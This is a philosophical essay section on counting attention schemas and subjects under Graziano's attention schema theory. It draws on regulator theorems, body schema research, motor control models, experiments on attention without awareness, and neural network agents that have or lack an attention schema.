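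Other recent results apply more widely, but they establish something closer to an implicit model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which it and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states forever. Given a set of joint states that the two never leave once they are in it, an observer can list the states of the environment that occur in this set with each internal state of the agent, and treat each list as what the agent believes when it is in that internal state. For instance, if the café controller is pushing right and all is going well, the pull must be to the left, so the observer attributes that belief to the controller. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed in this way change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input.

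Every good regulator therefore has a model in Virgo and colleagues' sense, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only a single, unchanging belief to it. The beliefs attributed to a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in, by contrast, would reflect real knowledge of the case. Virgo and colleagues add that a system generally has many valid interpretations and that the observer can choose among them.

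Ruffini replaces the yes-or-no question with a quantity, Δ, which is how many bits shorter the shortest description of the record of outcomes is when the regulator is on than when it is off. The probability that the regulator and the world share at least k fewer bits of information than Δ is at most a constant times 2^(−k). For k = 20, this bound is about one in a million times the constant. Good regulation is therefore strong evidence of shared information, but a regulator can share information with the world without containing a readable picture of it, as a key does with its lock.

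Similar results exist for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. An earlier proof showed that someone could approximately reconstruct such an agent's environment by querying the agent as a black box. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this proof to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cautions that its theorem shows that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, the rule by which it selects actions, but not how the agent uses that model. The reconstruction happens outside the agent, and no process inside the agent has to perform it.

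We can't use any of these theorems to count a system's schemas, because each assumes that somebody has already separated the regulator from what it regulates. Virgo and colleagues say that the observer chooses where to draw the agent's boundary. In the nursery machine, we could treat C1 as the regulator of A1, or C1 and C2 together as one regulator of both attention processes. If the machine regulates well, we will find a model either way.

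### A dilemma for the loop count

If an implicit model is enough for an attention schema, every competent controller of attention has one. Premise 2, which requires a schema to serve control, would then exclude no controller, and counting loops would amount to counting controllers. In the nursery machine, C1 and C2 would each have a schema of their own in addition to M. Requiring the implicit model to be nontrivial would exclude the doorstop, but any controller that responds to changes in attention would probably still qualify.

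If a schema has to be explicit, the pairing does exclude some controllers, but we can no longer infer a schema from good control. This undermines Graziano's inference that most mammals and birds have a schema because they control their attention effectively. An animal that steers its attention well must behave, to some extent, as if it were tracking its attention, but experiments would have to show whether it has a separate state that does the tracking.

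Graziano and Webb cite experiments on people, including one by McCormick in which a cue on one side of a screen told participants to attend to the other side. Participants could move their attention away from the cue when they were aware of it, but when they were unaware of it, their attention stayed on the cue's side and they did worse at the task. If one explicit state supplies both reports and control, it makes sense that the two fail together, whereas an implicit model gives us no particular reason to expect this. But perhaps the unseen cues were too weak to affect either reports or control.

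Another experiment makes that explanation less plausible. Participants identified letters in the centre of a screen while moving dots at the edge distracted them. They did worst when the motion was too faint to notice, presumably because they could suppress only motion they were aware of. This is evidence of a link between awareness and control, but it doesn't establish that the link is a model of attention. A controller that suppressed every distractor above a certain strength might produce the same pattern without such a model.

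I think the schema has to be explicit under attention schema theory, whatever the experiments show about control. According to premise 1, a system takes itself to be aware because of information in its schema, and it can't draw on information that exists only in how a controller responds. The requirement for an explicit model therefore comes from the theory's account of why people say they are aware, not from the regulator theorems.

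### Would the cerebellum be conscious?

A common objection to the theory is that it makes far too many things conscious. Engineers have built controllers with internal models for decades. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, seems to use such models too. *Neural mechanisms of learning and control* describes how it learns them, and Broucke uses regulator theory in *On the Use of Regulator Theory in Neuroscience with Implications for Robotics* to model its role in slow eye movements and in adapting movements to what a person sees. Yet nobody seems to have experiences that belong to their cerebellum. The objection is worse for someone who counts subjects by counting loops, because each person would contain many subjects if every pairing of model and controller added one.

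Part of the reply is that Conant and Ashby's theorem gives a necessary condition for effective regulation, not a sufficient condition for consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes this point in criticising attempts to derive machine consciousness from the theorem. Graziano can agree, since his theory requires a model of attention specifically, and the model's content must reach the processes by which the system forms conclusions about itself. A cerebellar model of how the eyes move fails the first requirement.

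*Neural mechanisms of learning and control* also reports growing evidence that the cerebellum is involved in cognitive functions besides movement, so perhaps it contains a model that helps steer attention. In that case we would need the second requirement. If the person's thoughts and reports about themselves can't draw on this model, it doesn't lead anyone to conclude that they are aware. If they can, the model is presumably part of that person's own attention schema, and the cerebellum still doesn't contain a second subject.

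A harder case is a computer's scheduler, which divides processing time among competing requests. Suppose it keeps a running record of which requests it is favouring, uses the record to adjust its priorities and displays the record on a screen. It then has competing signals and an explicit model of their competition, which it uses for both control and reports. The best reply is probably that the record, which might show that request 12 has 40 per cent of the processor, doesn't depict a self with a mental hold on request 12. So the scheduler can report how it allocates its time without reporting that it is aware of anything.

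It is hard to say how much the scheduler's record would have to change before this reply failed. *Book review* notes that there seems to be no sharp line between things that have an attention schema and things that don't, especially among unfamiliar kinds of computation. If so, some machines may have no definite number of attention loops, even if we know exactly how they work.

The replies about the cerebellum and the scheduler depend on what a model depicts and which processes can read it. They can't use premise 2, because the cerebellum's models and the scheduler's record all serve control.

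## How many body schemas does one body have?

Graziano explains the attention schema by analogy with the body schema. According to Graziano and Webb, the two also fail in the same way: each becomes inaccurate when something moves what it models and the model isn't updated. If the two are that similar, we can test a counting rule on body schemas first, where we already know part of the answer. A person has one body, and usually one agent moves it. It is much less clear whether the person also has only one body schema.

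### What the body schema does

To duck by the right amount when getting into a car, you need a model of your head's size. Graziano and Webb mention that women who wore feathered hats came to duck far enough to spare the feathers. If you leave your left hand under a table for a few minutes, your body schema gradually loses the hand's exact position, and your right hand can no longer point to it accurately from above. And if something nudges your hand nearer to a cup but the schema isn't updated, your next reach goes too far and may knock the cup over.

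Plenty of other knowledge helps people move. Someone cutting a cake into six slices may rely on the fact that 360 divided by 6 is 60, and nobody would call that a body schema. To exclude such cases, de Vignemont, Pitron and Alsmith (2021), in *What is the body schema?*, add two conditions. The schema must represent the body in a format that the motor system can use without translation, and it must guide movement as well as describe the body. They call the guiding function "coercive" because the motor system normally can't help using the schema.

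The second condition doesn't fit well with the attention loop, in which the schema describes attention and a separate controller steers it. If the attention schema were coercive too, some of the steering would happen inside the schema, and the model would be harder to separate from the controller. Graziano and Webb emphasize description, so perhaps they have a different view of the body schema.

De Vignemont and colleagues think that several representations in one brain meet their definition, so they treat "body schema" as the name of a genus with several species.

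### Two, three, six or more than thirty

Researchers usually contrast the body schema with the body image, which covers how people perceive and think about their bodies. The best-known evidence for the distinction is the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter strokes a participant's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand in sync. Most participants soon feel the touch on the rubber hand and judge their own hand to be closer to it than it is.

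In *Body schema and body image*, de Vignemont (2009) describes an experiment she ran with Marjolein Kammers and others that added movements to this set-up. Participants reached for the stroked hand with the other hand, reached with the stroked hand, or grasped a stick with both. Their hands followed much the same paths whether the earlier stroking had been in time or out of time, so the illusion had not misled their movements. When asked again where the hand was, they still misplaced it, even though they had just moved it accurately.

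Two patients with impaired touch provide a similar contrast. After a touch on the hand, JO could point to the spot on her own hand but not on a picture of the hand, while KE could point to it on the picture but not on his own hand. De Vignemont regards this pair as perhaps the most convincing case for a distinction between schema and image. But the separation isn't complete. In a later rubber hand experiment, researchers posed the fake hand as if it were about to grasp something, and the width of its grip affected how far participants opened their own hands.

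So there seem to be at least two body representations, but the same method keeps producing more. Some neuropsychologists split the body image into a visual map of the body and a store of knowledge about what its parts are for, which makes three representations in all. Longo (2016) reviews six. De Vignemont counts more than thirty disorders of bodily awareness and points out that if each involved the breakdown of a different representation, the result would be an "almost infinite list". Some researchers classify representations by whether they are conscious, others by how quickly they change or what they are for, so one author can call the body schema holistic while another says this of the body image.

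Only some of these representations are relevant to the loop, because the body image is mostly not a control model. But the body schema also has several parts, and de Vignemont describes it as a cluster. To reach for a light switch, the motor system needs an initial schema of the present posture and the arm's length, a predicted schema of the arm after the movement, and a schema updated with sensory feedback. We could call these three schemas or three states of one schema, and the science doesn't seem to depend on which we choose.

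### Schemas for tasks and schemas for limbs

De Vignemont and colleagues propose another division, by task, into a working schema that guides actions on the world and a protective schema that guides defence. The working schema represents the hands in most detail and readily takes in tools. After people had repeatedly used a long mechanical grabber, they reached with the bare hand as if their arm were longer, and the effect carried over to pointing, which they had never done with the grabber. The protective schema covers the whole body and normally leaves tools out, which is useful when a tool has to go somewhere that would injure a hand, such as a pot of boiling soup.

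If every task has its own schema, it is unclear where the list stops. De Vignemont and colleagues raise this worry and answer that they are dividing tasks at a high level, between exploiting the world and protecting oneself from it. That gives two schemas, but the number depends on how finely someone sorts the tasks. The two schemas are also not fully independent. They represent the same body, and each may supply starting assumptions for building the other.

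We can also divide the schema by body part. The physiologist Jacques Paillard suggested that it might consist of subsystems, one for each part of the body that acts. Suppose someone touches their foot with one hand and their face with the other. Local schemas for the arms, the leg and the head could each guide part of the movement, but something has to coordinate them, because moving one part of the body constrains what the others can do. The obvious candidate is a global schema, which represents how the parts fit together and adjusts the local schemas to match.

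De Vignemont and colleagues are not convinced that we need a higher model to unify the local body schemas, because the parts of a body are already joined. If the shoulder limits where the hand can go, feedback from the arm will reflect that limit, and the local schemas can learn it from that feedback. The brain also receives signals only about parts of the body, not about the body as an integrated whole. They leave the question open, but it matters for counting. If no higher model is needed, the body itself makes a person's many body schemas work as one system.

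They illustrate the point with an imaginary creature called Scatty, whose body consists of two detached hands. Scatty could hold an elephant's trunk with one hand and its tail with the other, which no normally built person could do. Nothing physical would coordinate Scatty's hands, so they could act together only if some representation or signal coordinated them.

### Many controllers and one arm

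The closest precedent for counting pairs of model and controller is a theory of how people learn to move. In *Multiple paired forward and inverse models for motor control*, Wolpert and Kawato (1998) start from the fact that the same muscle command has different results in different circumstances. A push that brings a full can smoothly to the lips would send an empty one flying. A single controller for every object and situation would have to be enormously complicated, so they propose that the brain has many controllers, each suited to a few contexts.

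Each controller, or inverse model, takes a desired movement and produces a command. It is paired with a forward model, which takes the command and the current state of the arm and predicts what the arm will do next. The brain then compares every prediction with what happens. If the forward model for empty cans has been accurate in the last moment, the can is probably empty, and the controller paired with that model should have most of the control.

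Wolpert and Kawato call each pair's share of control its responsibility. If eᵢ is the prediction error of pair i, and σ is a constant that sets how sharply errors count against a pair, the responsibility is

λᵢ = exp(−eᵢ²/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ²/σ²)

Dividing by the total makes the responsibilities add up to 1, so one pair can gain control only if others lose it. The muscles receive the sum of the controllers' commands, each multiplied by its pair's responsibility.

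This works only once the movement has begun and produced errors to compare. Each pair therefore has a responsibility predictor, which estimates the pair's share in advance from cues such as whether the can looks full. The brain multiplies this estimate by the exponential term for the pair's error and again divides by the total, much as a statistician combines a prior probability with new evidence.

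Suppose that a can looks full but is empty, that σ is 1, and that there are only two pairs. (The numbers are invented.)

| Pair | Force its controller proposes | Share before lifting | Prediction error | Share after the lift begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full can | 10 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| Empty can | 4 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

The arm starts with a force of 8.8, which is too much. After one comparison the force drops to about 6.1, and it keeps falling towards 4 as more errors come in. The shares also determine how much each pair learns. A pair with a high responsibility receives more of the error signal and changes more, so lifting an empty can does little damage to what the brain has learned about full ones. Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato simulated the scheme and found that it could learn to manipulate several different objects (*Multiple Paired Forward-Inverse Models for Human Motor Learning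 and Control*, 1998).

The behavioural evidence supports having several controllers more directly than it supports pairing each one with its own predictor. People can take hours to adapt when an experimenter distorts their vision or pushes on their arm, but they often return to normal almost at once when the disturbance stops. This suggests they switch back to an old controller, since unlearning a new one should take longer. In another experiment, a single visual target required one of two hand positions, depending on where the movement began. Participants learned both, and from starting points in between they moved to intermediate positions, as if blending two controllers. Neither finding requires the pairing. Wolpert and Kawato described the specific predictions of their model as untested when they published it.

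If they are right, neither one nor two seems quite the correct number of controllers for lifting the can, since the shares are 0.65 and 0.35. Counting every stored pair wouldn't help either. Wolpert and Kawato note that 32 controllers, each either contributing or not, would allow more than four billion combinations, enough for a new behaviour every second of one's life. Nobody would conclude that a person with 32 controllers was 32 agents, or that learning to use a new tool had added another agent.

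Someone who counts attention loops has a good reason not to count 32 subjects in the motor system, because the models there, like those in the cerebellum, are not models of attention. That reason wouldn't apply if the brain controlled attention in the same way. A person might have one pair of predictor and controller for searching a crowded table, another for following a voice in a noisy room and another for keeping watch. Each predictor would model how attention responds in its own context, and its controller would steer attention accordingly. These models wouldn't be merely implicit, because another process uses their predictions to assign responsibility. If each pair made a loop, learning to follow voices in noise would add a subject to the count.

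That result is surely wrong, and the motor case suggests how to avoid it. The pairs of models and controllers belong together because they compete for shares of a single total and their commands add up to one command for one arm. A counting rule could treat all pairs joined in this way as a single loop with many parts. But the count would then depend on how pairs are joined, rather than on the pairing of a model with a controller.

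### Lost limbs, lost senses and extra bodies

Models of the body sometimes outlast the parts they represent. The entry on bodily awareness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that people who have lost a limb can go on feeling it for decades, although they can see that it is gone and have to act without it. Some feel a phantom hand in a place where they can see a book. The brain of such a patient may represent two hands, even though a doctor can see that the patient has only one.

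The case of Ian Waterman, known in the literature as IW, is almost the reverse. At nineteen he lost all sense of touch and of limb position below the neck, though the nerves to his muscles still worked. He slowly taught himself to move again by watching his limbs. Shaun Gallagher and Jonathan Cole concluded that he lacked major parts of his body schema and made up for them with his body image, by deliberately monitoring what he saw.

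De Vignemont disagrees with this account and argues that such patients still have a body schema, which has come to depend on sight. They can still feel heat, cold and pain, and they keep their sense of balance, but with their eyes closed they don't know where their limbs are. With their eyes open they can move well enough that a stranger may notice nothing odd. De Vignemont compares them to blind people, who rely on position sense where others would use vision, and whom nobody describes as lacking a body schema. The patients' movements also become routine with practice, as driving does, so they can talk while they move.

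The dispute is partly about how to tell schemas apart. IW lost most of his body schema and uses something else if position sense is essential to one, but if a schema is whatever represents the body to guide action, he has one with different inputs. De Vignemont's view seems better supported, at least for movements that have become automatic, but neither view is a reason to count more or fewer agents moving IW's body.

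Other experiments leave the participant's body unchanged and try to make extra bodies seem to be theirs. In an early attempt by Heydrich and colleagues, participants in headsets saw something touch the backs of two virtual bodies a couple of metres in front of them. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that they might have more than one body. The median rating was 3 in one experiment and about 1.5 in another, so most people disagreed.

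Guterstam, Larsson and colleagues (2020), in *Duplication of the bodily self*, had more success by changing the viewpoint. Twenty people lay on a bed and watched a film of two identical bodies lying side by side, each of which they saw as if looking down at themselves. An experimenter stroked the participant's real body while a ball on a stick stroked the filmed ones. The strokes on each filmed body either matched the real strokes or lagged a second behind. When the strokes on both filmed bodies matched, participants had a significant illusion of owning two bodies.

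In two further experiments, with 28 and 30 people, a saw slid over the legs of one of the filmed bodies while electrodes measured the participant's skin conductance, which rises with stress. Guterstam and colleagues designed the second experiment to check whether people felt they owned both bodies at once or switched between them, and they took the results to support ownership of both. Making people feel that they were in two places was harder. Showing another 30 people one body in a corridor and the other in the testing room did not produce this feeling. An exploratory experiment that kept switching the viewpoint between two bodies gave what the researchers call preliminary support for it.

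Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Double body effect induced by integrating proprioceptive-vestibular and visual information*, used balance in place of touch. Forty people stood on a wobbly half-ball in a virtual gym and saw their avatar split into two, with their own viewpoint midway between them. Both avatars wobbled exactly as the participants did. Participants gave higher ratings to owning both bodies, and to their body being in both places, than they did when they stood on the floor and had no control over the avatars. But when asked in a separate test where they themselves were, most chose the single viewpoint in the middle.

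The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of matching what people felt to what they saw, because the control condition also removed the wobbling and the participants' control. Still, participants felt that they had two bodies in two places, and most also felt that they themselves were in a single place that neither body occupied.

A single body schema that the brain applied to both avatars would be enough to explain this, so we shouldn't infer that these people briefly had two. Each person had one set of signals from their muscles and inner ears and one body to balance, and the avatars copied its movements. To find out whether the brain can run two whole-body schemas, experimenters would have to give people two bodies that needed different movements at the same time. In the experiments so far, two bodies seem to people to be their own, but there is no sign of a second controller. Much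 the same is true of the nursery machine when an engineer edits its schema to depict two selves.

### The arms of an octopus

In humans, counting body schemas by agent, by skin or by skeleton gives the same number. Octopuses have a skin but no skeleton, and their arms control much of their movement. Each arm has about 44 million neurons, and the eight together have 70 per cent of the animal's total.

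Gottlieb and Fischer review what these neurons do, drawing largely on the philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante. The central brain doesn't seem to contain a point-by-point map of the body, probably because an animal without joints has no fixed landmarks for such a map. The brain sends out a general command, and the arm fills in the details using its own sensors and movement patterns stored in its nerves. To bring food to the mouth, for instance, the arm forms a bend rather like an elbow, and success depends on exactly where the bend is.

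An octopus might have nine local controllers, one in the brain and one in each arm, but it is less obvious that it has nine body schemas. A stored pattern for fetching food specifies where the arm should go, but that doesn't make it a model of the arm's current position that other processes could use for a different action. The arm must respond to its own position somehow, though its model of that position might exist only in those responses.

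An octopus is one animal if we count by skin, but up to nine systems if we count by independent control, since its arms control much of their own movement. Human bodies rarely force us to choose between these boundaries, because bones and joints connect the parts that a human brain controls.

### What could mark off one attention?

People who speak of "the" body schema seem to count schemas by the body they serve. There may be dozens of models, divided by task, limb or moment, but they all represent one body, which we can identify without using any of them. Researchers who want a finer count sort the models by task. Neither method requires counting a separate agent for each model.

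The same approach would let us count one attention schema for each attention, however many models a brain uses to track it. We would then need something that separates one attention from another, as skin and bone separate one body from another. Counting skulls gives the right number in ordinary people, but we can't use it for the nursery machine or an uploaded mind. It would also settle the number for a split-brain patient by anatomy, before anyone had looked at how the two hemispheres interact.

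Having one body is plausibly part of why human attention is as unified as it is. A person has one pair of eyes to point and one pair of hands to use, so signals that would lead to incompatible actions have to compete at some stage. But using the body to count attentions would make the number depend on what the system is attached to. Giving the nursery machine a second camera and a second set of arms shouldn't by itself create a second attention inside it. People can also attend to a memory or a sum while their bodies do nothing in particular.

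A more promising boundary is the limited capacity that signals share within attention, since processing one signal more deeply leaves less for the rest. Competition for this capacity might coordinate several models of attention without a master schema, just as the shoulder joint may coordinate the local schemas of the arm. If a model of visual attention and a model of auditory attention tracked processes that drew on the same capacity, each would register the effects of the other's successes as a change in its own domain.

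We can see a body's outline and check a patient's phantom arm against it, but attention has no visible outline. Graziano and Webb describe it as having no precise location and say that a model of it would depict something "without sharp borders". So the schema won't supply a boundary, and anyone who wants to draw one has to work it out from how signals affect one another. They may find that the signals interact more strongly in some places than in others, with no clear gap between.

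De Vignemont and colleagues point out that the body has vague boundaries too. No exact line separates the forearm from the hand, and they regard such divisions as partly products of the mind. But those are boundaries between parts, and the skin still encloses the whole body. For attention, the boundary of the whole may be vague in the same way as the boundary between the forearm and the hand.

The analogy fails more seriously because the two kinds of schema do different things. An extra body schema doesn't create an extra body. But according to attention schema theory, a system takes itself to be aware because of its attention schema, so the number of attention schemas could directly affect the number of subjects. A brain with two models of one attention, each linked to its own model of the self, might contain two sources of the thought "I am aware". If we counted subjects by counting what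 is modelled, we would still find one subject, just as we find one body, but someone who accepts the theory could reasonably object that a subject is not the thing modelled.

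## Does a controller without a schema count?

Suppose an engineer deletes M, the nursery machine's only schema, and leaves everything else running. C1 still steers A1 towards the child's face and C2 steers A2 towards the child's voice, but they now work directly from the camera and microphone signals, without a running description of which signals are getting the most attention. Counting controllers still gives two subjects, but counting schemas gives none. Counting depicted selves also gives none, because nothing in the machine now depicts a self as aware of anything. The same is true of counting attention loops, since a loop needs an explicit schema and C1 and C2 now have at most an implicit one.

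Attention schema theory predicts that attention would survive in the altered machine, since signals can compete without a model, but that the machine would control it less well. Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, compare attention with an arm. If the brain lacks a good model of the arm, the arm wobbles, is slow to leave a position that no longer suits the task, and gives way more easily when something pushes it. Attention without a schema should go wrong in the same ways.

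Experimenters can't delete a person's attention schema, but they can find cases where a person attends to something without being aware of it. According to the theory, the schema has failed to register that attention, so the person should have trouble controlling it.

### Attending to what you can't see

Some of the earliest evidence came from a patient with blindsight, a condition in which people deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but can still correctly guess what is there. Graziano and Webb report that when this patient directed attention to a place in the blind area, the patient did better on visual tasks there but remained unaware of the stimuli. So attention can help someone respond to a stimulus without making them aware of it. The case is weaker evidence that control of attention suffers without awareness, since the patient's attention seems to have gone where the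 task required. A defender of the theory could also reply that the patient's schema represented attention to the place and left out only the stimulus.

McCormick's 1997 cueing study was a better test of control because participants had to shift their attention from the flashed cue across the screen, and they could do this only when they saw the cue. Similarly, in Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe's 2006 study of distracting dots, participants failed to suppress the motion when they didn't notice it. Both results are hard to reconcile with the view that awareness is just a high level of attention, because the stimuli that people were unaware of influenced them more.

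Webb and colleagues measured such effects over time. In their first experiment, 75 people looked at a fixed point while a white spot flashed for about 50 milliseconds to the left or right of it. On a third of trials, no spot appeared. White rings then appeared on both sides. When the rings followed immediately, they usually hid the spot, and people reported seeing it on 30 per cent of trials, compared with 80 per cent when the rings came 50 milliseconds later. A slightly tilted line then crossed one of the rings, and participants pressed a key to show which way it leaned. They should respond faster to a line on the side where the spot had drawn their attention, so the difference in reaction time between the two sides measures how much attention the spot still held.

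The spot drew attention whether or not people could see it. Attention to the visible spot stayed roughly constant from 165 to 590 milliseconds after it appeared, while attention to the hidden spot varied significantly. At 270 milliseconds, the hidden spot drew more attention than the visible one. Webb and colleagues interpret this variation as the predicted instability. But they tested each participant at only one of five delays, with 15 people at each, so the variation is between the averages of different groups. It doesn't show whether any one person's attention fluctuated more when the spot was hidden.

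Another 75 people did the same task without having to report the spot, which made it irrelevant. After attending to something irrelevant, people usually avoid its location for a moment, an effect called inhibition of return. These participants did so at 485 milliseconds when the spot was visible but not when the rings hid it. The comparison between the two experiments is perhaps the study's best evidence for the theory. Attention to a visible spot lasted when people had to report it but turned into avoidance when they didn't. Attention to a hidden spot followed much the same course in both experiments, as if the controller couldn't adjust it to the task.

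The third experiment tested 26 people with a single pixel so faint that they saw it on only some trials. Fifty milliseconds after the pixel appeared, its contrast with the background affected attention more when people were sure they had missed it than when they were sure they had seen it. This matches the prediction that outside influences shift attention more easily when the schema has a gap.

### Learning a rule about an invisible cue

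Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020), in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, designed a task that separates awareness of a stimulus from awareness of what to do about it. This addresses the objection that all this is obvious because people can decide what to do about a stimulus only if they are conscious of it. A ring flashed as a cue for 35 milliseconds in one of ten places, followed by a grid of black rings. Half a second after the cue, a tilted line appeared in the cue's place or just to its left or right. For each participant, the line appeared on one particular side on 70 per cent of trials. If people respond faster to lines on that side than on the other, their attention has adapted to the pattern.

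A red cue remained visible despite the grid, but almost nobody noticed a black cue, which was the same color as the rings that followed it. The analysis excluded the few people who might have noticed it.

| Participants' awareness | Number of people | Advantage of the likelier side |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the cue and knew the rule | 28 | 8.9 ms |
| Saw the cue but didn't know the rule | 25 | 10.4 ms |
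| Unaware of both, 200 trials | 27 | 3.8 ms (not significant) |
| Unaware of both, last 100 of 600 trials | 36 | 10.7 ms |

The second group shifted their attention correctly without knowing there was anything to learn, so the shift doesn't require a conscious decision. The third group had no significant shift, although the hidden cue still drew their attention. This fits the theory, under which the controller can't adjust attention relative to the cue unless the schema registers that attention is on the cue.

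The second and third groups differ by 6.7 milliseconds, with a standard error of about 5.2 if we combine the published errors, so these two groups alone don't establish that hiding the cue mattered. The fourth group adds evidence that it did, because they also had no clear shift in their first 500 trials. But in the last 100 trials, their advantage was as large as that of people who could see the cue.

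Wilterson and colleagues speculate that the brain may learn to control attention in two ways, a fast one that uses the schema and a slow one that uses no model and gradually reinforces whatever works. If they are right, the slow route is the closest thing the human brain has to a controller without a schema, at least for attention to that one cue. But the slow route may build a model too, one that people can't draw on in their reports. That would be worse for the theory, because the brain would then have a working model of its attention to the cue without any awareness of the cue.

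A final experiment, in which people could see the cue but didn't know its rule, gives some support to the idea of a model. The learned shift carried over to neighbouring locations where participants hadn't been trained, which we wouldn't expect if they had formed a separate habit for each location.

### Other explanations of the human results

Webb and colleagues call the sceptic's explanation the "cognitive control hypothesis". They object that inhibition of return is usually automatic, and that 50 milliseconds is too short for a decision about a faint pixel. The second objection is also a problem for their own explanation. If there was no time for top-down control, it is unclear how a schema could have registered attention to the pixel and helped a controller regulate that attention.

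The brain may suppress only distractors above a certain strength. That could explain why the faint dots were disruptive, and it would also explain the missing inhibition of return. It doesn't so easily explain why the hidden spot held attention more strongly at 270 milliseconds, or why contrast had a greater effect on attention to pixels that people missed. Hiding the cue also required a change, such as to its colour or the timing of the rings, and that change might affect attention directly.

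Graziano's laboratory ran both of the more recent studies, but they have some independent support. Wilterson and colleagues cite a similar result from Travers and colleagues (2018). They also cite Lin and Murray (2015), who found that people were worse at adapting their attention to new patterns in their surroundings when they were unaware of the relevant stimuli. Researchers are more divided about inhibition of return, and have long debated whether it occurs without awareness. Webb and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't settle this, since it might have missed a weaker effect.

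Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that people control their attention to a stimulus better when they are aware of it. The experiments are weaker evidence that a model of attention is the reason for this better control.

### Agents with a removable schema

A researcher can remove the whole schema from an artificial agent. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a small network to catch a falling ball with a paddle. The agent's visual field was a ten-by-ten grid of pixels with a movable three-by-three spotlight. Each pixel outside the spotlight turned black or grey at random at every step, while those inside had no noise. The ball took ten steps to fall and changed direction at an unpredictable point, so the agent had to keep the spotlight on it to put the paddle in the right place.

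The agent's schema was a second grid, which showed where the spotlight was but nothing about the ball. The agent gained half a point for every step on which the spotlight covered the ball and lost half a point for every other step. It also gained two points for a catch and lost two for a miss. After 150,000 training games, agents with the schema averaged about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking and 0.8 out of 2 for catching, so they kept the spotlight on the ball for about 8.5 of the ten steps and caught 70 per cent of the balls.

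When Wilterson and Graziano blanked the schema in agents that had learned to use it, performance fell sharply, as expected when agents lose an input they rely on. Agents trained without a schema from the start provide more telling evidence, reaching only about 0.4 for tracking, or 5.4 steps out of ten. They could in principle have found the spotlight by looking for the clear patch in the noise, but they didn't learn to do it well. Wilterson and Graziano concede that more training or a larger network might have made up for the missing schema.

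In these experiments, the designers built in the schema. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* instead gave an agent an extra grid containing a black square, which the agent could move separately from its spotlight, and left it to find a use for the square. The table gives average scores when half the pixels outside the spotlight were black.

| Spare grid | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
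|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the square as it has learned to | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square always copies the spotlight's position | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Square moves at random in the test | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Grid removed for the test | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| No grid in training or test | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent had come to use the square to keep track of its own attention. From the spare grid alone, a separate network could work out the spotlight's exact position 61 per cent of the time, against 1.6 per cent by chance. Much of this accuracy came from the square and spotlight both moving down one row per step, since the network still reached 40 per cent when the square moved randomly. A fairer measure of what the square added is the rise in accuracy from 60 per cent with the visual field alone to 81 per cent with the spare grid as well.

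How much the agent needed its schema depended on the noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight was easy to see, and moving the square at random did little harm. The agent could control its attention by looking at the spotlight, much as IW controls his limbs by watching them. Even then, the trained agent's square carried information about the spotlight. An agent can therefore have a state that tracks its attention while hardly depending on that state.

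A schema doesn't improve performance on every task either. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, added one to picture-classifying networks that use the attention mechanism of transformers, the design behind most current language models. The schema made no significant difference to how well they classified. It helped when one network had to judge whether a record of another's attention was genuine or scrambled. Accuracy was 81 per cent when both networks had schemas, 71 per cent when only the network that produced the record had one, 55 per cent when only the network judging it had one, and 53 per cent when neither did. So the schema mostly made a network's attention easier for other networks to interpret. Pairs of networks with schemas also did better at colouring in a picture together without overlapping.

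*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) reports that a module inspired by Graziano's theory has more general benefits, including better performance on noisy and unfamiliar data. But the module both summarises a transformer's attention and controls it, so we can't tell how much of any improvement comes from the model of attention and how much from better control.

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, removed a self-model that monitored an agent's internal state, not just its attention. The agent saw one of two noisy cues, moved to a zone that stood for its answer, and sometimes bet on whether it was right. It answered correctly 88.5 per cent of the time with the self-model and 88.2 per cent without it. But without the self-model, its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure of this fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance.

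The accuracy stayed stable because Phua had wired the agent's actions to bypass the self-model, so it isn't a discovery about self-models. The agent is still a useful example of a system that acts equally well with and without a model of itself, but can report on itself accurately only with one. Premise 1, that a system takes itself to be aware because of its schema, is about what a system can conclude about itself, which can't be inferred from good performance on a task.

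### Poor control is not the absence of a subject

The agent experiments support the claim that a schema can make attention easier to control, especially for a small network in a noisy world, but not the further claim that a controller without a schema isn't a subject. If a much larger network learned to track the ball perfectly without a schema, that would weaken Graziano's explanation of why brains evolved one, but the network would still lack the information from which to conclude that it was aware. And even if every controller without a schema performed badly, a bad controller could still belong to a subject on a theory that ties experience to attention itself.

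The human experiments come closer to the question of awareness but don't answer it. They provide evidence that a person can attend to something without being aware of it. Someone who counts one subject per controller can accept this and say that the subject is unaware of some of the things that attention reaches. The participants also never lost their schemas. Even when the rings hid the spot, people were aware of the rings and the tilted line. A gap in the schema removes an item from what a subject takes itself to be aware of, but it doesn't change the number of subjects.

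The artificial agents really do lack the schema in one condition, but we have no independent way of telling whether there is a subject in either condition. Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" to whether their agent is conscious. If its information could be put into words, they suggest, it would describe a third thing, besides the ball and the paddle, that moves, can be directed, and makes the ball available when it covers it. They think people's descriptions of consciousness contain similar information. But the agent can't report anything, and its nearest thing to a model of itself is a row of pixels for the paddle. By the theory's own formula, S+A+V, it has a sketch of A and almost no S, so it isn't a clear case of a subject even with its schema.

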